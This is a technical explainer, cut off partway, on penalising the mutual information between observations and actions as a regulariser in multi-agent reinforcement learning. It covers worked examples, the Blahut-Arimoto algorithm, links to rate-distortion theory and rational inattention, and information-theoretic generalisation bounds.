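# Limiting the information a policy uses, as a regulariser in multi-agent learning

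## Policies as information channels

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent has a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Designers often add a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that favours some policies over others that earn similar reward. One proposed regulariser treats the policy as a communication channel from observations to actions and penalises each bit of information that passes through it. Its advocates hope this will produce simpler policies that still work when other agents change, fail or are replaced.

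### Agents that learn together

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) sets out the standard model. At each step, each agent receives its own observation of the environment's state, which it can't see directly, and picks an action. The agents' actions together determine the next state and, in the cooperative case, a single reward for the whole team. Memory is useful because the agents don't see the full state, and a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Below, π(a|o) is the probability that an agent takes action a given o, where o is everything the policy takes as input, including any remembered history.

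To any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Because they are learning too, the same action in the same state leads to different results early and late in training, a problem called non-stationarity. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) offers a partial solution, based on the fact that the probability of reaching a given next state no longer depends on the other agents' policies once you condition on every agent's actions. Its algorithm, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic, a network that estimates future reward and sees the actions of all agents, and an actor, the policy, which sees only the agent's own observations. Only the actors are used after training. Amato calls this pattern centralised training for decentralised execution, and it is the most common one in the field.

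A well-informed critic makes learning steadier but does not stop the actor from overfitting to the agents it trained with. Lowe and colleagues warned that policies overfitted to their competitors are "brittle". Cooperative agents can also overfit to their training partners. In a minimal example from *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), one training run settles on "always pick green", another settles on "always pick purple", and agents from the two runs fail when paired.

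Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the size of the effect by repeating the same two-player training several times, changing only the random seed, and then pairing players from different runs. In laser tag on the smallest map, the average return fell from 30.44 with the original partner to 20.03 with a partner from another run, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, where players see less of the game, the loss was 71.7%. In an apple-gathering game it was 0.3%, presumably because the players have little need to coordinate.

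These losses persisted for years in harder games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the cooking game Overcooked V2 for self-play, in which an agent trains only with copies of itself. On one kitchen layout, such agents scored 172 with their training partners and 36 in cross-play, where partners come from separate runs. On another layout, the scores were 145 and −81. Coding agents, which are language models that write the policy as a program, test it and revise it, have since closed most of this gap. On the same two layouts, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 174 with their own partners, and 196 and 172 in cross-play. This method uses no information penalty, so it is a strong baseline for anyone who proposes the penalty as a way to prevent clashing conventions.

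An agent can react to a partner's quirk only by acting differently when it sees the quirk. Mutual information measures how much an agent's actions depend on what it sees, so penalising it discourages such reactions.

### Counting the bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. Let p(a), the marginal action distribution, be the frequency of each action averaged over all observations. The entropy of the actions is

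H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

which is 1 bit for two equally frequent actions and 0 for an agent that only ever does one thing. The conditional entropy H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, for someone who knows the observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)].

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Mutual information ties these together:

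I(O;A) = H(A) − H(A|O) = E[KL(π(a|o) || p(a))],

where the expectation E runs over observations. The two expressions agree because averaging π(a|o) over observations gives back p(a), so that the log p(a) terms sum to H(A) and the log π(a|o) terms to −H(A|O). On the left-hand reading, I(O;A) is the amount by which knowing the observation reduces uncertainty about the action. On the right-hand reading, it is the average distance between what the agent does on a particular observation and what it does in general.

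Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, explicitly treat the policy as an information channel. Limiting how much information the channel can carry forces the agent to discard whatever in its input has little effect on reward. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, review a related channel that runs from an agent's beliefs about its environment to its actions. The rate of this channel is the average number of bits it carries per decision.

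An agent receives one of four equally likely observations, o₁ to o₄, and chooses between two actions, left and right. The table below shows five policies it might follow, with every quantity in bits. The last column gives the average KL divergence from a fair coin flip, which we will need for the comparison with entropy bonuses.

| Policy | Entropy of actions, H(A) | Entropy left once o is known | Policy information, I(O;A) | Average KL from a coin flip |
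|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left on o₁ and o₂, right on o₃ and o₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left on o₁ only, right otherwise | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Even split as above, with the wrong action 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The constant policy and the coin flip both use 0 bits because their actions don't depend on the observation, even though the first is perfectly predictable and the second is completely unpredictable. The even split uses 1 bit, and making it err 10% of the time nearly halves that information.

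These figures depend on both the policy and how often each observation occurs. Suppose a new partner behaves so that only o₁ and o₂ occur. The even-split agent now always goes left, and its policy information drops from 1 bit to 0, although its policy hasn't changed. In a task with many steps, the agent's actions also influence what it observes next, so changing the policy changes the mix of observations over which the bits are averaged.

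With a penalty, the agent maximises expected reward minus β × I(O;A), where β is the reward subtracted per bit. A larger β means a tighter limit. (Leibfried and Grau-Moya write this coefficient as 1/β, so a larger β in their notation means a looser limit.) Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, show how a learning agent can apply the penalty at each step. Their agent keeps a running average of its own actions as an estimate of p(a), and each step's reward falls by β × (log π(a|o) − log p(a)). For the error-prone policy in the last row of the table, the log difference for the intended action is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. A mistake is rarer on that observation than in general, so its log difference is negative, about −2.32 bits, and raises the reward. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values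 average to the 0.53 bits in the table.

### Deterministic and continuous policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action on the same observation. It is easy to get its policy information wrong, and the first paper to carry this penalty into multi-agent games did so. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidation via Policy Information Regularization in Deep RL for Multi-Agent Games*, state that the mutual information of a deterministic policy is always 0, on the grounds that the state fully determines the action. What the state's full control makes zero is the conditional entropy H(A|O). The mutual information is then everything that remains, so for discrete actions

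I(O;A) = H(A).

This is 0 only if the agent always takes the same action, and it can be as high as log₂ of the number of actions. The policies in the third and fourth rows of the table are both deterministic, and they use 1 and 0.81 bits. So the penalty can still reduce the information a deterministic agent uses.

Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, cause a different difficulty because they can carry infinitely many bits about an observation. If the angle is exactly half of a continuous sensor reading, anyone who knows the angle can recover the reading to every decimal place. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) states the general result that, in deterministic networks with strictly monotone activation functions, the information between the input and a layer's output is infinite for continuous inputs and a constant independent of the network's weights for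 discrete inputs.

A deterministic function of a continuous input typically passes on infinite information about that input, but there are exceptions. *GILBO* (2018) points out that a function which returns only the sign of a continuous number between −1 and 1 passes on 1 bit. Rounding also makes the information finite. Storing such a number in the usual 32-bit format leaves 26 bits, but this figure reflects the storage format more than anything the agent has learned.

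The usual fix is to add noise. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, explain that adding Gaussian noise to a network's output makes the information finite, provided the output has finite variance. They also prove that the information stays infinite if the noise only switches units on and off at random, unless the switching cuts off the flow altogether. By the standard formula for a Gaussian channel, if the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the noiseless action, at most ½ log₂(1 + 100), or about 3.3 bits, can get through. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises this limit by nearly a bit without changing the underlying rule, so a figure in bits for a continuous policy means little unless the noise level is reported with it.

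### How the penalty differs from an entropy bonus

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms already reward randomness through an entropy bonus, which increases with H(π(·|o)), the entropy of the agent's choice of action given each observation. For a fixed set of actions, this is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence between the policy and a uniform distribution, because that divergence equals the log of the number of actions minus the entropy. The information penalty has the same form but a different reference distribution. Leibfried and Grau-Moya let the reference distribution vary, and the one that minimises the penalty is the agent's own marginal p(a).

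An identity connects the two charges:

average KL from uniform = I(O;A) + KL(p(a) || uniform).

An entropy bonus thus penalises both using information and having a favourite action. The agent that always goes left incurs no information penalty but loses a full bit of entropy bonus. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx object to the bonus for this reason in *Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization*. It makes policies spread probability over every action, which may be undesirable when some actions matter much more than others. In a game where one of eight actions is nearly always right and another is nearly always disastrous, the entropy bonus keeps pushing the agent back towards the disastrous one. The information penalty pulls the agent towards its own habits instead, so it does not have this effect once the agent has learned to avoid that action.

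The two also differ when weighted very heavily. A large enough entropy bonus makes the agent pick actions at random, whereas a large enough information penalty makes it stop responding to its observations. Malloy and colleagues note that the agent may do this either by acting uniformly at random or by repeating one action everywhere. Any influence the reward still has can then determine which of these the agent learns.

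### Fewer bits, simpler policies, better generalisation

The penalty may reduce information without making the policy simpler, and a simpler policy may not generalise, so each claim needs its own evidence.

A penalty on policy information reduces the measured information almost by construction, if training finds a good solution and the measurement is sound. In two small grid worlds, Wu and Sims found that stronger penalties went with lower policy information. For continuous actions, sound measurement is the weaker of these two assumptions. Adilova and colleagues describe cases in deterministic networks where the true value is infinite and the estimate reflects the estimator's settings, such as the width of the bins into which it sorts outputs.

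A policy can use little information and still be complicated to describe. Suppose a car sees its distance to an obstacle as one of 1,000 equally likely values and either brakes or does not. One policy brakes at the 500 shortest distances, and another brakes at 500 distances from an arbitrary list. Both use exactly 1 bit, though the first fits in a short sentence and the second takes close to 1,000 bits to write down. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) makes the general point that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a deterministic function, since shuffling the inputs leaves it unchanged. Its remedy is again noise, of a kind that makes the choice less certain near the boundary between one answer and the other, so that the number of bits reflects the geometry of the rule. The information penalty alone does not supply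 this noise or shrink the network that computes the policy.

Generalisation means performance under conditions that were absent from training. In experiments on the information penalty, the word has referred to at least three different tests.

New dynamics are changes in the environment itself, such as different physics or obstacles in new places, and can occur without other agents. Wu and Sims found that a stronger penalty reduced the drop in return just after such a change, but also lowered the return that the agent eventually reached. So even within one kind of test, whether a stronger penalty helps depends on when you measure the return.

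Cross-play measures how well an agent works with new partners, which are people or competent agents from another training run. An agent can fail this test even if its policy uses very little information. If actions are labelled by colour, for example, "always pick green" and "always pick purple" are both 0-bit policies, but they clash. (If the agent must first look for the green card, the same convention uses more than 0 bits.) *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) had earlier found, in this kind of test, that agents trained with the same partners could not cooperate with a new one.

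Failing teammates are partners that break down or turn hostile during a task the team already knows. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) addresses this case with an objective that averages over scenarios in which some agents follow a worst-case policy while the rest carry on. Coping with a hostile teammate calls for relying less on what it does, while working with a capable but unfamiliar teammate may call for watching it more closely, which uses more information.

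## The trade-off between reward and information

The theory begins with one agent that makes a single decision. The agent sees an observation o with probability p(o), chooses an action a, and earns a reward R(o,a). Its choice doesn't affect p(o). This assumption makes the problem solvable, but it fails in sequences of decisions, where earlier actions affect later observations.

### The best policy at a given price

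Suppose the policy may carry at most C units of information. The agent then has to

maximise E[R(o,a)] subject to I(O;A) ≤ C.

A Lagrange multiplier β turns the limit into a penalty, so the agent maximises E[R(o,a)] − β × I(O;A), the penalised objective from before. β is the extra reward that one more unit of capacity would bring. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), an economics paper on choices between separate options, describes it as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks. β is zero when the agent has more capacity than the task can use.

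Natural logarithms make the algebra tidier. They measure information in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, and β is then the reward given up per nat. The action probabilities for each observation must also add up to 1, which takes one more multiplier per observation, μ(o). The full Lagrangian is

E[R(o,a)] − β [I(O;A) − C] − Σₒ μ(o) [Σₐ π(a|o) − 1].

Now raise a single probability π(a|o) slightly. Expected reward changes at the rate p(o) R(o,a). Information changes at the rate p(o) log[π(a|o)/p(a)]. (Raising π(a|o) also raises p(a), but the constants that this produces cancel.) At the best policy the effects balance, so

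R(o,a) − β log[π(a|o)/p(a)] = μ(o)/p(o).

The right-hand side is the same for every action. Solving for π(a|o) gives

π(a|o) = p(a) exp(R(o,a)/β) / Z(o), with p(a) = Σₒ p(o) π(a|o),

where Z(o) = Σₐ p(a) exp(R(o,a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Futrell (2021), in *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production*, reaches the same formula in a model of how people pick a word while a similar word distracts them.

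In this formula, the agent starts from how often it takes each action overall, p(a), and shifts probability towards actions that bring more reward on the current observation. Each extra β of reward multiplies an action's odds by e, or about 2.7. When the penalty on information, β, is small, even slight differences in reward decide the action, but as β grows the policy stays closer to p(a).

An exponential is never zero, so any action that the agent uses on one observation has some probability on all of them. A deterministic policy that responds to its observations is therefore never optimal when the information penalty has positive weight. *Random Discrete Adjustment* treats it as a basic result that penalising information makes the best choice random. If p(a) is uniform, the formula reduces to the logit model that econometricians often use for household choices.

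### A matching task

An agent sees "left" or "right" with equal probability. It earns 1 for the matching action and 0 for the other. By symmetry p(a) is ½ for both actions and drops out of the formula, which leaves

probability of a match = e^(1/β) / (e^(1/β) + 1).

The average reward equals this probability. The information, in bits, is 1 − h, where h is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with the same probability.

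| Price β, per nat | Average reward | Policy information, in bits | Reward minus information cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.044 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.473 | 0.717 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.870 | 0.831 |

At β = 1, the agent's optimal policy is wrong more than a quarter of the time. Perfect accuracy would require 1 bit (0.693 nats) of information, leaving a net reward of 0.307 after the information penalty. Ignoring the observation gives a higher net reward of 0.5, because it uses no information.

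The reward-information curve plots the best achievable reward against the information allowed. Here the reward starts at 0.5 with no information. The first 0.160 bits add 0.231 to the reward, the next 0.313 bits add 0.150, and the last 0.527 bits add only 0.119. With information measured in nats, the slope at any point is the penalty per nat, β, at which the agent would choose that point.

Such a curve always has diminishing returns in a single-decision problem. A policy that picks at random between two others for each decision earns the average of their rewards. It uses at most the average of their information, because I(O;A) is a convex function of the policy when the observation probabilities are fixed, as Tishby and Polani point out in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. The curve therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points.

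The penalty can remove a response entirely, as well as make it noisier. Suppose "left" now comes up 80% of the time. At β = 1 the best policy is to always choose left, which earns 0.8 and uses no information. The agent begins to react to "right" only when β falls below about 0.72. In a team, the rare observation that the agent ignores above this threshold may be a teammate breaking down.

### Solving the two equations

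The formula for π needs p(a), and p(a) is an average of π. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, named after Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto, who published it in 1972, gets round this by alternating:

1. Start with a policy that gives every action some probability on every observation.
2. Average the policy over observations to get p(a).
3. Put this p(a) into the exponential formula to get a new policy, and go back to step 2.

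This procedure works because both of its steps maximise the same objective, E[R(o,a)] − β E[KL(π(a|o) || q(a))], in which a free distribution q(a) replaces p(a). The best q for a fixed policy is that policy averaged over o, and the best policy for a fixed q is the exponential one. Neither step can lower the objective, and convexity ensures that any local maximum is global. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the gap to the optimum after M rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/M. For a uniform starting policy over n actions, their bound becomes β ln(n)/M.

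In the matching task with β = 1, suppose the agent starts with a habit of choosing left 90% of the time. This falls to 86.4% after one round, 82.3% after two and 65.8% after six, and approaches 50% with further rounds.

The requirement in step 1 is necessary because an action with p(a) = 0 stays at zero. In the matching task, "always left" therefore satisfies both equations, yet it nets only 0.5, compared with 0.620 for the best policy. This is a counterexample to Futrell's claim that any solution of the equations minimises the cost function. The best policy may also not be unique. If two actions earn the same reward on every observation, the agent can divide its choices between them in any proportion without lowering its net reward, so the penalty does not push two separately trained agents towards the same policy.

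Stopping the algorithm early can also give misleading results, as an example in the 2023 review by Arumugam and colleagues shows. An agent chooses among three slot-machine arms, and its beliefs about their average payoffs centre on −1, 0 and 1. The channel takes a sample from these beliefs as input and outputs an action. When the penalty on information is small, the agent picks each arm with about the probability it assigns to that arm being the best. As the penalty rises, it drops the worst arm, then the middle one, and plays only the best. At very high penalties, up to 10,000 per nat, it ends up choosing uniformly at random.

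The exact solution would not choose at random, because always playing the best arm uses no information and so incurs no penalty, whatever the penalty weight. The random choices are most likely left over from the uniform policy with which the algorithm starts. At a penalty weight of 10,000, each round multiplies the odds of the best arm over the middle one by only about 1.0001. A neural network trained under a heavy penalty could also behave in a way that reflects its initialisation more than the objective.

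### Any default policy gives an upper bound

A learning agent often doesn't know its own p(a) exactly. Suppose the designer replaces it with some other distribution q(a), a default policy that ignores the observation. The identity that linked the information penalty to an entropy bonus holds for any such q(a), as splitting the logarithm in two shows:

E[KL(π(a|o) || q(a))] = E[log π(a|o)/p(a)] + E[log p(a)/q(a)] = I(O;A) + KL(p(a) || q(a)).

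A KL divergence is never negative, so the average distance from any such default is an upper bound on I(O;A). The bound is exact only when q(a) = p(a). A poor estimate of p(a) can therefore overstate the information used but not understate it, provided the average over observations is accurate.

KL regularisation with a fixed default charges the agent for this upper bound, and an entropy bonus does the same with a uniform default.

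The choice of default changes what the agent learns. In the matching task with "left" 80% of the time and β = 1, an agent with a uniform default chooses the matching action with probability 0.731 on either observation, using 0.104 bits and earning 0.731. With an adaptive default, which follows the agent's own p(a), the agent always goes left, uses no information and earns 0.8. Leibfried and Grau-Moya found the same contrast in a grid world. Under a very heavy penalty, the values computed with a uniform default fall to those of random behaviour, while the values computed with an adaptive default fall only to those of the best policy that ignores the state.

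The bound holds only if the default policy ignores the observation. Many algorithms penalise distance from an earlier policy that depends on the observation. An agent that copies the earlier policy exactly incurs no penalty, however many bits of information that policy uses.

### From Shannon to bounded rationality

Claude Shannon studied the constrained problem in 1959, decades before it was used in reinforcement learning. His rate-distortion theory finds how few bits a message needs when the receiver can tolerate some error. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) gives the modern definitions. For a source X, a copy Z and a distortion d(X,Z) that scores the error, the rate-distortion function is the smallest I(X;Z) that keeps the average distortion at or below a level D. Its inverse, the distortion-rate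 function, is the smallest average distortion for a given number of bits. If the observation is the source, the action is the copy and lost reward is the distortion, then the distortion-rate function is the reward-information curve turned upside down. Futrell notes that Shannon's paper briefly mentioned a connection with control theory, and that economists were the first to develop it.

In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that limited decision-makers satisfice, which means they take an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An agent with an information penalty fits this description only loosely, because it still optimises, with the limit built into the problem. Arumugam and colleagues observe that researchers have usually treated satisficing and this kind of analysis as opposed.

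*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) lists several other ways to make Simon's idea precise, including policies within a set distance of the best, limits on the complexity of the program that an agent runs, and collections of simple rules of thumb. These measure different things. A policy can have low mutual information and still be hard to compute, like the braking rule that needs an arbitrary list of 500 distances.

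Christopher Sims brought the channel into economics under the name of rational inattention. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) let people's actions depend on their observations only through a channel of finite capacity, and showed that this limit can play much the same role as adjustment costs or the need to infer the truth from noisy signals. His handbook chapter, *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (2010), presented the theory as a promising common explanation for some of the frictions and delays in economic models. The early applications assumed Gaussian uncertainty, which is only sometimes optimal under the limit. Sims dropped this assumption in *Rational Inattention* and solved a two-period saving problem under other conditions. Choices between separate options, like those in the matching task, need this more general treatment.

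Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derived a trade-off from axioms about the cost of resources and called it "free utility", after free energy in physics. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) develops the parallel. The exponential formula for choices has the same form as the formula for the probabilities of a physical system's states, with β in place of temperature. Tishby (2010) went further and argued in a talk that Shannon's measures are the only consistent way to trade information against future reward. The mathematics from physics is useful, but a shared formula is weak evidence that mutual information is the right cost for a brain or a computer.

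An argument based on search is more concrete. Suppose an agent draws a candidate action from p(a), accepts it with probability exp[(R(o,a) − R*)/β], where R* is the highest available reward, and draws again if it rejects the candidate. The actions it accepts follow the exponential formula exactly. In the matching task at β = 1, the agent always accepts a match and accepts a mismatch 37% of the time. It needs 1.46 draws on average and ends with a match 73.1% of the time. At β = 0.5, it needs 1.76 draws and ends with a match 88.1% of the time. A smaller penalty on information thus corresponds to a longer search.

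Ortega and colleagues simulated a search of this kind over a million candidate policies and found that reward rose more and more slowly as the search grew longer. They also point out that adding candidates does not affect the agent's performance as long as the spread of rewards stays the same, whereas an exhaustive search has to examine every candidate.

### From one decision to many

In most tasks an action affects what the agent observes next, so the obvious replacement for R(o,a) is Q^π(o,a), the expected total reward from taking a on o and then following the policy π. In their 2022 survey, Arumugam and colleagues write the objective as maximising E[Q^π(O,A)] subject to I(O;A) ≤ C. They note that this matches rate-distortion theory imperfectly. The source and the distortion are fixed in Shannon's problem, but Q^π, which stands in for the distortion, changes whenever the policy changes.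 The source changes too if the observations come from the agent's own behaviour.

A small extension of the matching task has both complications. An agent first chooses between a gate and a corridor. The gate leads to the matching task, and the corridor gives a reward of 0.7 whatever the agent does there. If we count information separately at each of the two steps, the first choice uses none, because there is only one starting observation.

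If there is no penalty for using information, the gate is worth 1 and the agent chooses it. At β = 1 the gate is worth 0.731, because the agent will make mistakes behind it, so the value of the first action depends on the policy for the second. An agent that considers only future reward still chooses the gate. For an agent that also counts the future information penalty, the gate is worth 0.620 and the corridor 0.7, so it takes the corridor and never sees "left" or "right" again. At β = 0.5 the gate is worth 0.717 after the penalty, and this agent chooses it again.

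Several researchers treat this kind of avoidance as an opportunity. van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, study how local decisions can reduce the sensory information that an agent must process later. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, in *Robust Predictable Control*, make a similar point about agents that learn to prefer states where decisions are easier. But for anyone who wants simpler policies, avoidance makes low policy information harder to interpret, because the agent may be handling hard situations by a simpler rule or may be staying away from them.

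Eysenbach and his co-authors add that an agent can use past information to avoid looking at later observations. The basic penalty is no lower for an agent that does this. For example, an agent that alternates left and right by counting its steps is perfectly predictable from its last action, but if the step count is part of the observation o, its policy information is one bit per step. The reference distribution p(a) has no memory, so the penalty counts any regular pattern over time as a response to the observation.

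Tishby and Polani were among the first to work out the sequential problem in full, for an agent that can in principle see the whole state. They add up the information processed at each step, from the present into the indefinite future, and call the total information-to-go. It satisfies a recursion like the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Information-to-go is broader than policy information because it also counts information that the environment processes. It has one term for the agent's choice of action, log[π(a|o)/p(a)], and another for how far each transition departs from a reference distribution over states.

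They tested the method on a small maze, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. When the penalty on information was very large, the agent wandered almost at random and took a long time to arrive. With smaller penalties, its routes became shorter and its choices less random. As the penalty approaches zero, the method selects, among the policies with the highest reward, one that needs the least information. The calculation converged to a single policy for each positive penalty they tried, but they left the proof of convergence to later work.

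Leibfried and Grau-Moya explain why that proof is hard. If only the agent's choices carry a cost, the value of an observation under the best policy for a given p(a) is

V(o) = β log Σₐ p(a) exp{[R(o,a) + γ E V(o′)]/β},

where o′ is the next observation and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. With a fixed p(a), this is the "soft" Bellman equation of entropy-regularised and KL-regularised learning, and an algorithm can update each state separately. With an adaptive p(a), a change of policy in one state alters p(a) and therefore the cost of acting in every other state. The usual convergence proofs no longer apply directly. Leibfried and Grau-Moya's own proof covers the Blahut-Arimoto rounds for a given estimate of V. For the whole procedure, in which V changes too, they have only the evidence that it converges in grid worlds.

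The theory so far also assumes the rewards are known, but a learning agent has to discover them by trying actions. Arumugam and colleagues criticise methods based on policy information for having no principled way to explore. They favour using rate-distortion theory differently, to limit how much the agent tries to learn about its environment. The agent aims for a simplified model that takes fewer bits to identify, and accepts some loss of reward.

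Researchers have handled the shifting mix of observations in different ways, so their figures for policy information are not always comparable. Some average over the states that the current policy visits. Tishby and Polani average over all states equally, which keeps the distribution fixed but includes states the agent may never visit. Leibfried and Grau-Moya reject a fixed distribution for simulated robots because the robot's possible states are hard to specify in advance, and instead average over the agent's stored past experience. Under the last two approaches, the p(a) in the penalty differs from how often the agent currently takes each action. By the inequality for default policies, the penalty averaged over the states the agent currently visits is still an upper bound on the information it uses in those states.

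## Whether using less information must improve generalisation

The argument for an information penalty is that a policy that uses fewer bits is less able to depend on quirks of its training conditions, so it should do better when those conditions change. A similar-sounding theorem in learning theory is about different information, namely what the learned parameters retain about the training data, and a penalty on policy information doesn't limit that.

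### Three kinds of information

Policy information, I(O;A), is the amount of information an action gives about the observation. Many agents also compute an internal signal Z, such as the output of a hidden layer, and I(O;Z) is the amount of information Z contains about the observation. Let D be the training data and W the parameters that training produces from it. I(D;W) is the amount of information W contains about D, and it measures how strongly W depends on the particular data drawn. I(O;A) and I(O;Z) describe how a finished policy processes observations, while I(D;W) describes the training procedure.

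If the action depends on the observation only through Z, then I(O;A) ≤ I(O;Z). This is the data-processing inequality, which Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, state as the rule that processing a signal further can't add information. To prove it, split the information that Z and A jointly carry about O in two ways:

I(O;Z) + I(O;A|Z) = I(O;A) + I(O;Z|A).

Once Z is known, the action A gives no further information about O, so I(O;A|Z) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(O;Z) = I(O;A) + I(O;Z|A). The last term is never negative, so I(O;A) ≤ I(O;Z).

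So limiting the information in the internal signal also limits the information in the actions, but the reverse isn't true. For example, a driving network can copy an entire camera image into its hidden layers and still output only "brake" or "don't brake".

No such inequality connects I(O;A) with I(D;W). A rule written before any training that copies a 20-bit sensor reading into the action has 20 bits of policy information, but its I(D;W) is zero. "Always pick green" uses no policy information, even if the training data determined which colour the agent would settle on.

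### What the parameters retain

The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

|expected gap| ≤ √(2σ² I(D;W)/n),

with information in nats. The theorem assumes that the n data points are independent draws from one distribution, and that new data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss between a and b qualifies, with σ = (b − a)/2.

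The proof compares the loss of the parameters W on their training data D with their loss on a fresh dataset. If W is almost independent of D, the two cases are almost the same, so the average loss over many data points can't differ much between them.

Suppose an agent trains with 1,000 partners, drawn independently from some population, and its loss with each partner lies between 0 and 1. Then σ = 1/2. If the parameters contain 50 nats of information about which partners it met, the bound is √(2 × 0.25 × 50/1,000), or about 0.16. On average, the agent's loss with new partners from the same population exceeds its training loss by at most that much. Fifty nats is about 72 bits, so the same bound holds for any procedure that picks one of 2⁷² possible policies.

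In this example, n is the number of partners, regardless of how many steps the agent plays with each. A thousand snapshots of one partner's training run would not count as 1,000 independent draws. The figure is an average over possible sets of training partners. The corresponding result in Xu and Raginsky's paper requires about 78,000 partners for a gap of at most 0.16 in 95% of training runs. A small gap doesn't imply a good policy, since an agent that ignores its training data has an expected gap of zero and may play badly with everyone.

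At the other extreme, the bound can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the example of continuous parameters that are a deterministic function of continuous data. *Slicing Mutual Information Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks* (2024) describes a refinement by Bu and colleagues that tightens the bound by replacing I(D;W) with the information that W holds about each data point separately.

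A designer who wants this guarantee can penalise I(D;W) directly. Xu and Raginsky show that doing so leads to the Gibbs algorithm, which picks parameters at random, exponentially favouring those with low training loss. This rule has the same exponential form as the best policy under a given information penalty, but its channel runs from dataset to parameters instead of from observation to action.

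A large I(D;W) need not mean poor generalisation, either. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners that fit 4,096 noisy training labels almost perfectly. A learner that fits them all must store about 2,437 bits of label noise, and its Xu–Raginsky bound is at least 0.45, however much data it gets. Yet the learners' errors on new inputs exceed the unavoidable minimum by 0.001 to 0.131. The best learner keeps the wrong labels in a table that it uses only for inputs it has seen before. For other inputs, it takes a majority vote among similar examples.

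These learners differ in what Nikolaou calls expressed information, which is how much a learner's prediction on a new input varies from one training sample to the next. The entropy of a learner's outputs, pooled over training runs, equals the information those outputs carry about the input plus the expressed information. If training is equally likely to produce the "always green" and the "always purple" agent, the outputs carry 0 bits about the input and the expressed information is 1 bit. A penalty on policy information does not reduce that 1 bit.

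### A memoriser that uses almost no information

Suppose an agent observes a string of 20 random bits, such as its partner's last 20 moves, each left or right. It earns 1 for correctly saying whether the number of ones is odd or even (the string's parity). A policy that always answers correctly uses exactly 1 bit of information, but writing it as a lookup table takes 1,048,576 entries, one for each possible string.

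The table below compares three ways an agent that trains on 1,000 random strings might arrive at its policy. Policy information is averaged over all possible strings, and the last column is the Xu–Raginsky bound with σ = 1/2.

| How the agent gets its policy | Policy information | I(D;W) | Correct on new strings | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supplies the parity rule in advance | 1 bit | 0 | 100% | 0 |
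| It picks the best of 2²⁰ parity rules, one for each set of positions | 1 bit | at most 14 nats | practically 100% | 0.08 |
| It lists the odd strings from training and answers "even" to all others | 0.006 bits | about 4,000 nats | 50% | 1.4 |

The memorising agent is perfect in training and no better than chance afterwards, yet it uses far less policy information than the agents that generalise. It answers "even" nearly all the time, so its actions carry almost no information about a typical string. The penalty would not separate it from the others in training, because about half the training strings are odd and all three policies therefore use about 1 bit on the training set.

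In the second row, the guarantee comes from the short list of candidate rules, which limits how much information about the data the parameters can contain. The guarantee does not depend on the size of the output.

### Bounds for an internal signal

Several researchers have tried to prove that compressing the internal signal prevents overfitting. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that the gap shrinks with 2^I(O;Z)/n, so that each bit removed from the signal would roughly halve the data required. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a stronger version for an encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, that is fixed independently of the training data. The gap then shrinks roughly as

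√([I(O;Z|Y) + 1]/n),

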